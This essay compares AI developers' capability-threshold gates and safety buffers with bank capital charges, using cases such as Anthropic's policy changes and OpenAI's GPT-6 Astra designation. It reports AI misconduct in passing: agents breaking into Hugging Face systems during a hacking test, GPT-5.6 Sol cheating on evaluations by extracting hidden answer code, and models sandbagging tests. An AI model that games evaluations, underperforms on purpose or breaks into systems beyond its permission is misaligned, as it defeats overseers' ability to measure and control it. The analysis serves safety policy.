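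Even a developer that takes elicitation seriously can make mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had substantially understated its models' abilities was low. The first policy had also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that evaluators could tell a model was approaching a threshold while it was still well short of it, but the company had not designed its evaluations in one area to measure that margin. It then dropped the figure because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise one.

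At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The scores alone don't decide this, because the group also considers how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make decisions about releasing models. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, afterwards.

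If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer must decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and it has more numbers to go on at this stage. OpenAI's staff choose a measure for each safeguard and the level it must reach. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has classifiers and monitoring as a backup for requests the model doesn't refuse. When OpenAI announced the result, it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

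Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its classifiers, and it set a goal of building an internal method that finds them at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal for its biological weapons classifiers in October. Better attacks help the company find weaknesses before others do, but comparing its method with the outsiders' work doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

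The release decision should depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes this risk largely in words rather than numbers. It calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment, meaning dangerous goals or behaviour that its developers didn't intend, throughout its conduct and without anyone knowing. If such misalignment did exist, the report says, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm. These phrases cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.4 per cent. If they mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent, it is 2.25 per cent, more than five times as high.

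OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose different conditions. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Under the Basel formula, by contrast, another bank's reckless lending never lowers the charge on a loan.

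### What the companies' rules require

Three of the leading developers attach different duties to their thresholds.

| Developer and level | What the written rule requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security controls during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be sufficient |
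| Google DeepMind, alert threshold | A closer assessment and a response plan |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | General release only after a company body accepts the case that the model is safe |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | At least the existing "ASL-3" protections, including classifiers, access controls and stronger security |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
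| Anthropic, automated AI research | A list of security, monitoring and testing measures, with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

The requirements of OpenAI's "High" level depend on the risk category. In AI self-improvement, it requires only better security, because OpenAI treats the level mainly as a warning to prepare for the next one. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model misbehaving when OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale.

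The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for dangerous abilities. As a safety buffer, the company runs early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. After an alert, staff assess how close the model has come and plan a response. This resembles the amber zone that the Basel Committee introduced for trading desks, except that a bank pays a calculable surcharge for a desk in the amber zone, while Google DeepMind decides the consequences of an alert itself.

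OpenAI's rule for the Critical level has a different weakness, which is that the company itself writes the specification that ends a halt. When the framework came out in 2025, a critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it wasn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by deciding that its safeguards were good enough. That decision may be right in a particular case, but no outsider could say in advance what would justify it.

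Each company writes its own thresholds, so a "High" rating at one has no exact equivalent at another. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Ruled out, not ruled out and crossed

After an evaluation, the developer rules out that the model has reached the threshold, cannot rule it out, or concludes that the model has crossed it. The second finding matters because of the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they couldn't, the company treated the doubt as a reason for stricter safeguards.

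In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold in its policy at the time for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Even though Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had already promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

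When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the threshold of giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers for dangerous biological content and better protection of the model's weights.

By February 2026, Anthropic had come to see this "zone of ambiguity" as a lasting problem. Quick biology tests can show that a model is weak, since a model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a novice through the work. Once models began to pass them, the tests were of little use, because a person needs more than correct answers to make a weapon in a laboratory.

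Slower tests may not settle the matter. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that models clearly crossing its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertainty can justify a company adding safeguards to its own model, but it is a weak argument for asking everyone else to do so.

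A bank that is unsure of a very low probability of default can keep using its best estimate until it learns more, but a developer in the zone of ambiguity must either apply the safeguards or leave them off. Anthropic chose to apply them, which in effect lowered the level of proven capability at which safeguards take effect.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. Anthropic's policy therefore requires at least the ASL-3 protections for this model, but not the wider coverage that the company plans for models able to help create novel weapons.

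### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for a model that crossed a threshold, whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3 replaced that rule in February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the upper-level requirements alone. The ASL-3 safeguards had proved manageable, but the company feared that some later ones would be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could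 have kept the old rule by writing easy requirements for the upper levels, but decided that this would undermine the rule's purpose.

What Anthropic now plans to do alone can fall far short of what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends that every leading developer show that even well-resourced groups couldn't use such a model to cause catastrophic harm or steal its weights. Meeting that standard would probably take far stronger security. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

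Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, but only for models that have crossed, or will soon cross, the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one competitor with weak safety measures is close behind. Anthropic does not promise a delay when a model crosses a biological threshold, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

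The new policy requires more explanation from the company. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If the company's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.

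This change reduces the gate's power to stop a model. Anthropic argues that pausing while others continue could let the least careful developers set the pace, and that a promise it didn't expect to keep would have had little value. But the change also makes the company harder to hold to account. Outsiders could previously ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place, but now they have to judge whether a long argument about risks and benefits is convincing.

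Anthropic has since activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report that Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarised in November, shortly before the company was due to list its shares. This second-hand account gives little information about how well the new rule works.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two of the three findings in less than a month. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra.

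In an accident in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its controls when the Astra results arrived.

| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Paused some work with code and internet tools, and later paused some training for two weeks |
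| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | Finding still open | Kept its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads on hold |
| 28 August | New safety requirements in place | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Astra designated Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release and limited advanced cyber functions to selected testers |

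The gate was responsible for only some of this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, and OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in. But some of the controls followed directly from the finding of 7 August. That day, the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra because the model might be Critical. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it checks.

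When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it had already applied the stricter controls for more than three weeks, and it announced in the same statement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The designation therefore changed less than its name suggests. Development did not stop completely during those weeks, because work that met the new security rules could continue. OpenAI could regard this as compliance because the framework called for a halt only until the company specified adequate safeguards, although someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 might have expected a fuller stop.

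The evidence for the designation also required judgement. Experts watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer behind it. The model also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. The threshold, however, refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI had to infer from a few targets what Astra could do to others. Given that doubt, the company chose the more serious rating.

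OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Ordinary users got a model that refuses many cyber requests, with stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considered risky. The company planned to give the model's advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to more people doing defensive security work. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Under a rule with only two outcomes, OpenAI would have had to either withhold the model from everyone or give everyone the same access.

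By November, OpenAI had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research in closed environments to use by employees and then by the public, so a model can pass one gate and stop at the next. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access because at that stage it has the least evidence about how they will behave.

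### How far the decision is binary

The determination can fairly be called binary. OpenAI either rates a model High or it doesn't, and a set of written duties either applies or doesn't. A company may also find that it cannot tell whether a model crosses a threshold, but this third finding usually leads to one of the same two outcomes. In May 2025, Anthropic had not proved that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but gave it the same safeguards as a model that did.

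The word "gate" is less accurate for what happens after a developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can make its classifiers stricter, monitor more activity, delay a release for two weeks or two months, or give some functions to a hundred people and others to millions. It can also set different conditions for its own employees, trusted security researchers and the public. Two releases on the same side of a threshold may therefore differ widely in their safeguards, timing and access.

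Although safeguards can vary, the rule still isn't graduated. The Basel formula specifies how much more capital a bank needs when a PD rises from 0.75 to 1.00 per cent. OpenAI's advisory group considers a model's capability when it judges the safeguards, so it can ask for stronger safeguards on a more capable model, but the framework doesn't specify how much stronger. Within the same category, a model that barely reaches High and one that falls just short of Critical have the same written requirements. Any difference in their safeguards depends on the judgement of the people making the decision.

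## What an estimation error costs under a charge and under a gate

A firm that underestimates its risk usually saves money. The bank that estimated a PD at 0.75 per cent instead of 1.00 per cent needed €0.76 million less capital, and a developer that wrongly finds its model below a threshold avoids paying for safeguards. The cost to society is the extra expected harm, most of which falls on people outside the firm, minus whatever the firm saved. An error can therefore save the firm a great deal and cost society very little on balance, or save the firm little and cost society a great deal.

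### A small error in a capital charge

An error of e in estimated risk changes the charge by a × e, where a is the slope of the charge, or the extra capital required per unit of estimated risk. On the €100 million loan, the slope between PDs of 0.75 and 1.00 per cent averages about €3 million per percentage point. An error of 0.25 percentage points moves the charge by about €0.76 million, and an error half as large moves it by about half as much.

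Capital is expensive for a bank because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. If the difference is 5 cents a year for each euro, the understated PD saves the bank about €38,000 a year on this loan.

To work out society's loss, suppose the regulator has set the charge so that one more euro of capital would bring exactly as much benefit as it costs. If a euro of capital also costs society 5 cents a year, the last euro required yields 5 cents of benefit a year through fewer bank failures and bailouts. The euros before it yield more because they absorb likelier losses. Assume the yield rises by 1 cent for every million euros the bank is short.

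The first missing euro then costs society nothing on balance, because it would have cost 5 cents and yielded 5 cents of benefit. The last one, €0.76 million below the right level, would have yielded 5.76 cents, so society loses 0.76 cents without it. The average loss is 0.38 cents on each of the 760,000 missing euros, or about €2,900 a year, which is less than a tenth of what the bank saves.

If the shortfall doubles, the bank's saving also doubles, but society's loss quadruples to about €11,600, because twice as many euros of capital are missing and the average loss on each has doubled. In general, the loss is c × (a × e)² / 2, where c is the rate at which the yield rises as capital falls short. When the charge is close to the right level, a small error therefore costs society little, although the bank still gains in proportion to the error.

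The result depends heavily on regulators setting the charge well. If they have set it so low that another euro would yield 8 cents and cost 5, even the first missing euro loses 3 cents. The same error then costs society about €25,700 a year instead of €2,900, and most of that loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square.

### A small error near a gate

An error that leaves the estimate on the same side of the threshold changes nothing for the developer. An error that moves it across means the developer pays either the full cost of safeguards or none of it. That cost can include computing power for monitoring, staff time, and revenue lost when legitimate users leave because classifiers block their requests. Anthropic found that its ASL-3 safeguards came at "reasonable costs" to the company's operations. A delay may cost more. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer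 that holds back a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

The loss to society does not necessarily jump in the same way. Whether a dangerous model that slips just under the line is a disaster depends on where the line is.

Suppose again that capability is scored from 0 to 100, and that safeguards cost $300 million for any model. They prevent $300 million of expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) for a model that scores 50, and $20 million more for each point above that. The threshold should then be 50. If a model with a true score of 51 is measured at 49, the developer omits the safeguards and saves $300 million, while other people face $320 million of expected harm that the safeguards would have prevented. Society's net loss is $20 million, a fifteenth of what the developer saved.

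The people exposed to the $320 million of harm are not the ones who save the $300 million, so they have no reason to think the error is small. But the net loss is the right figure for judging whether a rule balances harm against cost sensibly, and it is close to zero for a model very close to the threshold.

The average loss over many models takes a few steps to derive.

1. Suppose the tests underestimate every model by e points. They misclassify the models whose true scores lie between the threshold and e points above it.
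2. Let g be the share of models per point of the scale near the threshold. The misclassified models are then g × e of the total.
3. The net benefit of safeguards is zero at the threshold and rises by b for each point above it. It ranges from zero to b × e among the misclassified models, with an average of b × e / 2.
4. Multiplying the share of models by the average loss gives g × b × e² / 2.
5. If the tests overestimate by e points instead, models up to e points below the threshold get safeguards that cost more than they are worth, and the loss is the same.
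6. Real errors vary from model to model. If they average zero and have a standard deviation of s, the average of e² is s², so the average loss per model is g × b × s² / 2.

The last step holds for any errors that average zero and don't depend on the model's true score, whether or not they are normally distributed. If one model in a hundred falls at each point of the scale, the net benefit rises by $20 million a point, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average loss is 0.01 × $20 million × 5² / 2, or $2.5 million per model tested. Doubling the standard deviation raises the loss to $10 million.

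So society's loss grows with the square of a small error under a gate, as it does under a well-set charge. Small errors near a gate are not socially disastrous when the threshold is in the right place and harm rises steadily through it. A charge spreads the losses thinly over every misjudged loan, while under a gate the whole loss comes from a few models near the threshold. The developer's saving is also concentrated there, which matters for deliberate misreporting.

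### Misplaced thresholds

No developer has published a calculation showing that its threshold sits where the benefit of safeguards equals their cost. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), thresholds often neglect outside factors such as who is trying to do harm and by what means. Because these factors vary, two models with the same ability can pose quite different risks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies another problem with the common practice of comparing a new model with existing AI models instead of with what people can do without AI. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, so developers can come to accept a level of danger they would have rejected if it had arrived all at once.

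Suppose the benefit of safeguards equals their cost at 50, but the developer has set its threshold at 60. Even with perfect tests, models between 50 and 60 would go without worthwhile safeguards, at an average loss of $10 million per model tested. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points add only the usual $2.5 million, because overestimates now bring safeguards to some models that need them, which offsets the extra damage from underestimates.

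A consistent underestimate is much worse, because it pushes in the same direction as the misplaced threshold. If the threshold is d points too high and the tests read m points too low on average, the loss per model is:

g × b × [(d + m)² + s²] / 2

Tests that read 5 points low on average add $2.5 million to the loss if the threshold is in the right place, and $12.5 million if it is 10 points too high.

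There are good reasons to expect tests to underestimate what a model can do. Testers may fail to draw out an ability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that a company may underestimate the risk of cyberattacks if its tests ignore what an expert attacker could do with the model. Bengio and colleagues also report experiments showing that models can perform worse in tests than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. Other errors make models look more capable than they are, as when a model finds the right answers on a multiple-choice test by a shortcut, which Bengio and colleagues also describe. The balance between these errors probably varies between tests, so a developer cannot assume that they cancel out.

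### Abrupt harms and large errors

The derivation also requires the benefit of safeguards to rise steadily through the threshold, but for some dangers it may not. If making a weapon takes ten steps, a model that can guide a novice through nine may be of little use, while a model that can guide them through all ten may be very dangerous.

Suppose safeguards still cost $300 million but prevent almost no harm below a score of 50 and $800 million of harm above it. Missing a model that is even barely above the threshold then costs society a net $500 million, and applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them wastes $300 million. With the same 5-point standard deviation, the average loss per model is about $16 million, more than six times as high as before. The alarm about small errors is justified in this case, because the average loss also grows in proportion to the error rather than to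 its square.

Most real dangers probably increase steeply over a range of scores rather than beginning at a single score. If a model gets each of the ten steps right 80 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole sequence 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it completes the sequence 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. The squared rule still applies to errors that are small compared with the range over which the danger increases, although b is large. Current tests can't easily establish how steep the increase is for a real biological or cyber threat, as Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory trial suggests.

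Large errors can be ruinous under either kind of rule. In the steady example, a model with a true score of 80 that passes the gate with an estimate of 49 costs society a net $600 million, thirty times as much as the model with a true score of 51. An average over many models also gives little information about irreversible harm, which is one reason to keep gates.

### Errors that many firms share

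The loss of €2,900 on the bank loan was calculated on the assumption that the rest of the banking system stayed the same. Stronger banks can buy the loans or take over the customers of a single bank that is a little short of capital, but if every bank is short, there are no strong buyers, and all of them may cut lending at once. The harm from each euro of missing capital therefore depends on how much capital other banks are missing.

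Suppose 100 banks each get their capital wrong by €1 billion. If about half err upwards and half downwards at random, most of the errors cancel and the typical total error is around €10 billion. If all of them err downwards, the system is €100 billion short. If the damage grows with the square of the total shortfall, the shared error does about a hundred times as much damage, even though each bank's error is still €1 billion.

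Banks can make the same estimation errors. They may estimate PDs from the same run of good years, and all banks with internal models use the correlations in the Basel Committee's formula, so a mistake in those correlations affects them all. Behn and colleagues found an aggregate capital gap in Germany. A continuous charge is particularly vulnerable to shared errors, because many small understatements can build up without any bank crossing a line that would draw a supervisor's attention.

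AI developers can also share errors. They run many of the same public tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models may have the same vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. But the harm doesn't accumulate as it does in banking, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases a dangerous model without safeguards, compared with 10 per cent if all five make exactly the same errors.

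Shared errors look better on that count, but they are likely to last longer. When one developer misses an ability that four others have found, the four can warn it, but a flaw in everyone's tests may go unnoticed until somebody uses the missed ability to do damage.

### The size of a safety buffer

The discussion so far has mostly treated an unneeded safeguard and a missed danger as equally bad at equal distances from the threshold. If a missed danger is much worse, the developer should act before the measured score reaches the threshold.

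Suppose missing a danger causes 20 times the loss of applying unneeded safeguards, and let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Leaving out the safeguards has an expected loss of 20 × p. Applying them has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p), because they are wasted if the model is under the threshold. The two losses are equal when p is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. A developer that accepts the 20-to-1 ratio should apply the safeguards at any higher probability, even when the model probably does not need them.

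Engineers use the same reasoning when they inspect products against a limit. A guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. If the limit is T, the reading is y and the measurement error is normal with standard deviation s, the guide gives the probability that the true value is within the limit as N((T − y) / s), where N is the same normal probability function as in the Basel formula. For that probability to be 20/21, the reading must be 1.67 standard deviations below the limit. One of JCGM's examples is a limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water. With a standard deviation of 1 nanogram per litre and the 20-to-1 ratio, an inspector should reject any sample that reads above 8.3.

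The table applies the formula to an AI threshold at 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to unneeded safeguards | Probability at which to act | Buffer in standard deviations | Measured score at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 50.0 |
| 5 times | 16.7% | 0.97 | 45.2 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 1.67 | 41.7 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 2.33 | 38.3 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3.09 | 34.5 |

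People will disagree about the ratio. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that stakeholders differ in their tolerance for false alarms and missed dangers when thresholds trigger audits. But raising the ratio from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles the buffer, so this disagreement matters less than the quality of the tests. Halving the standard deviation halves the buffer at every ratio, which gives a developer that dislikes acting early a reason to pay for better tests. The buffers for the highest ratios are the least reliable because they depend on very large errors being as rare as the normal curve implies.

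The rule assigns the same loss to every missed danger, however far the model is above the threshold. Suppose instead that the loss from either kind of error starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, but grows 20 times as fast for a missed danger. The best buffer then shrinks to about 1.2 standard deviations, because the most likely misses are close to the threshold and do little damage. If the two losses grow at the same rate, as in the first gate example, the best buffer is zero.

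A developer should also correct for any known tendency of its tests to underestimate capability. If scores are 5 points too low on average, the 20-to-1 buffer rises from 8.3 to 13.3 points. JCGM's simple formula suits cases where the measurement supplies nearly all the information, but a developer may also have evidence from before the test. If every recent model has been much more capable than its predecessor, the developer has reason to act at a still lower score. No buffer for measurement error can correct for a badly chosen threshold. JCGM takes the limit as fixed and treats doubts about where it should be as a separate matter.

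European rules already call for something similar. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, allows a provider to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and requires it to report the safety margins behind that judgement. The uncertainties it lists include evaluations that fail to draw out a model's full ability and safeguards that users get around. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, reads the chapter as requiring providers to quantify the margin. To do that properly, a provider would need to estimate how wrong its tests tend to be. Anthropic found that kind of precision lacking when it dropped its sixfold buffer.

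On this arithmetic, it makes sense to apply safeguards when a company cannot rule out a danger. Even a small probability that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon was enough to justify Anthropic's safeguards, because they were affordable and the potential harm was thousands of deaths.

### Errors as delays

A borrower's risk may hardly change for years, but AI models keep getting more capable, so a developer that misses a threshold crossing will probably detect it in a later model, once the ability is more obvious. The error then delays the safeguards by e / v months, if capability rises by v points a month and the tests underestimate it by e points.

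*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this process mathematically. In the model, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per step of AI progress, and the tests detect each level at a given rate. The estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. When the threshold is 5, good tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate take 1.5 steps on average and have nearly a 10 per cent chance of missing the crossing.

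Bova and colleagues use illustrative numbers, but in their model a delay in detection can quickly become a complete miss. When they assumed that almost no tests existed for dangers above level 6, just past the threshold, the weaker set of tests had a 40 per cent chance of never detecting the crossing. When they put the threshold beyond the point where tests became scarce, the chance of a miss exceeded 80 per cent with either set. A developer therefore needs good tests for abilities beyond the threshold as well as below it.

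An evaluation in June 2026 gives an idea of how long the delays could be. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, that the model has an even chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

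Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table compares each result with a hypothetical gate at 40 hours, assuming the best models' time horizon doubles every four months.

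| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Position relative to a 40-hour gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 7.3 months short of it |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.3 months past it |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | More than 11 months past it |

Going from 11.3 to 71 hours is a factor of 6.3, or 2.65 doublings, which takes 10.6 months at four months per doubling. The start of the safeguards would therefore shift by nearly a year depending on which of two defensible methods is used to score the same test runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. On that range the gap is between 9 and 14 months. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, which METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would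 be more than a year and a half.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Based on the general trend and other test results from OpenAI, it concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it did not believe that Sol reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This makes the highest number hard to believe. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest number would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, which is at least plausible. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review its post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

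Sol is an extreme case, but ordinary statistical uncertainty also amounts to months of progress. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which spans about nine months of progress at a four-month doubling time. When METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it updates the results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A gate at 40 hours would therefore be in the region where Bova and colleagues found that most crossings go undetected.

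A safety buffer would help with this. The interval around the lowest reading implies a standard deviation of a little under one doubling on its upper side. With the 20-to-1 ratio, the developer should act at about 13.6 hours, which is within the range METR can measure. The drawback is that safeguards would start about six months before the best estimate reached 40 hours.

Sol's reading of 11.3 hours falls just short of even this lower gate, but its interval covers only statistical error, not the doubt about how to treat cheating. If the interval is read as a statement of probability, the chance that the true figure is above 40 hours is 2.5 per cent, below the 4.8 per cent at which the developer should act. If discarding the cheating attempts is the right method, that chance is roughly three in four, judging by the lower side of the interval this method produces. A developer that gives the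 method even a one-in-twenty chance of being right should therefore put the overall probability at about 6 per cent and apply the safeguards.

The cost of a delay grows with the square of its length because the monthly loss rises at a steady rate. Suppose the monthly net benefit of safeguards is zero when the best models cross the threshold and rises by $10 million each month after that. A 3.3-month delay in applying safeguards then costs society about $54 million, and a 7.3-month delay costs about $266 million. These figures apply only if the developer can still add safeguards when it discovers the error, which it cannot do for a model whose weights it has already published.

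OpenAI's decision about Sol did not depend on a 40-hour time horizon. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in AI self-improvement. A developer using a 40-hour gate would have had to choose one reading, or one side of the threshold, in June. A bank in similar doubt has an easier choice. If it cannot tell whether a borrower's PD is 0.5 or 2 per cent, the charge on a €100 million loan is €5.57 million at the lower PD and €9.19 million at the higher, and the bank can use an estimate in between while it waits for better data.

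## How banks understate risk under a continuous charge

A bank that is unsure of a borrower's probability of default has a reason to choose an estimate near the bottom of the plausible range. Under a continuous charge, any cut in the estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold, so it can gain from understating the risk even when it isn't near a threshold.

### The incentive to shade

Suppose the charge rises by a for each unit of reported risk, and the bank reports m units less than its best estimate. It saves a × m. Shading also has costs. Staff must find and defend the more favourable method, the supervisor may object, and the bank will make worse loans if its own managers believe the figures. These costs probably rise faster than the shading does, because a small understatement looks like an ordinary difference of opinion and a large one doesn't. If they come to k × m² / 2, the bank's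 net gain is:

a × m − k × m² / 2

If a bank understates its risk by *m*, understating it slightly more saves *a* per unit and costs *k* × *m* per unit. The bank does best where the two are equal, at *m* = *a* / *k*. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 2, it understates its risk by 0.5, which saves 0.5 and costs 0.25 in total.

The amount by which a bank understates its risk does not depend on its true risk. A bank with a risk of 3 reports 2.5 and a bank with a risk of 30 reports 29.5, whereas under a gate, mainly the firms close to the threshold are tempted to understate. If every bank had the same k, the regulator could correct for this by adding a flat 0.5 to each charge. Multiplying the charges by 1.5 would work less well, because the steeper slope would raise the understatement to 0.75. In practice, k differs between banks. A bank with scrupulous staff and a k of 10 understates its risk by only 0.1,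 while a bank with a k of 1 understates it by 1. Adding a flat 0.5 would overcharge the first by 0.4 and undercharge the second by 0.5.

On a €100 million loan with a true PD of 1.00 per cent, a percentage point of PD is worth about €3 million of capital. If each euro of capital costs the bank an extra 5 cents a year, *a* is €150,000. With a *k* of €600,000, the bank understates PD by a quarter of a point, reporting 0.75 per cent. If the bank is so short of capital that a euro of it is worth 10 cents a year, it understates PD by about half a point. For a borrower with a PD of 0.10 per cent, the capital curve is more than five times as steep, and with the same *k* the bank would report the lowest PD the rules allow.

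So there should be more shading at low PDs, at banks that are short of capital, and where k is low because the supervisor has little to check an estimate against.

### Germany's staggered switch to internal models

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 was close to an experiment on this question. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 applied to use internal models, but these made about half of the loans. Each of the 45 moved its portfolios to the new rules one at a time, over as much as five years, as supervisors approved the models. During that time it reported probabilities of default (PDs) for all of these loans, but only the PDs for portfolios already under the new rules affected its capital requirement.

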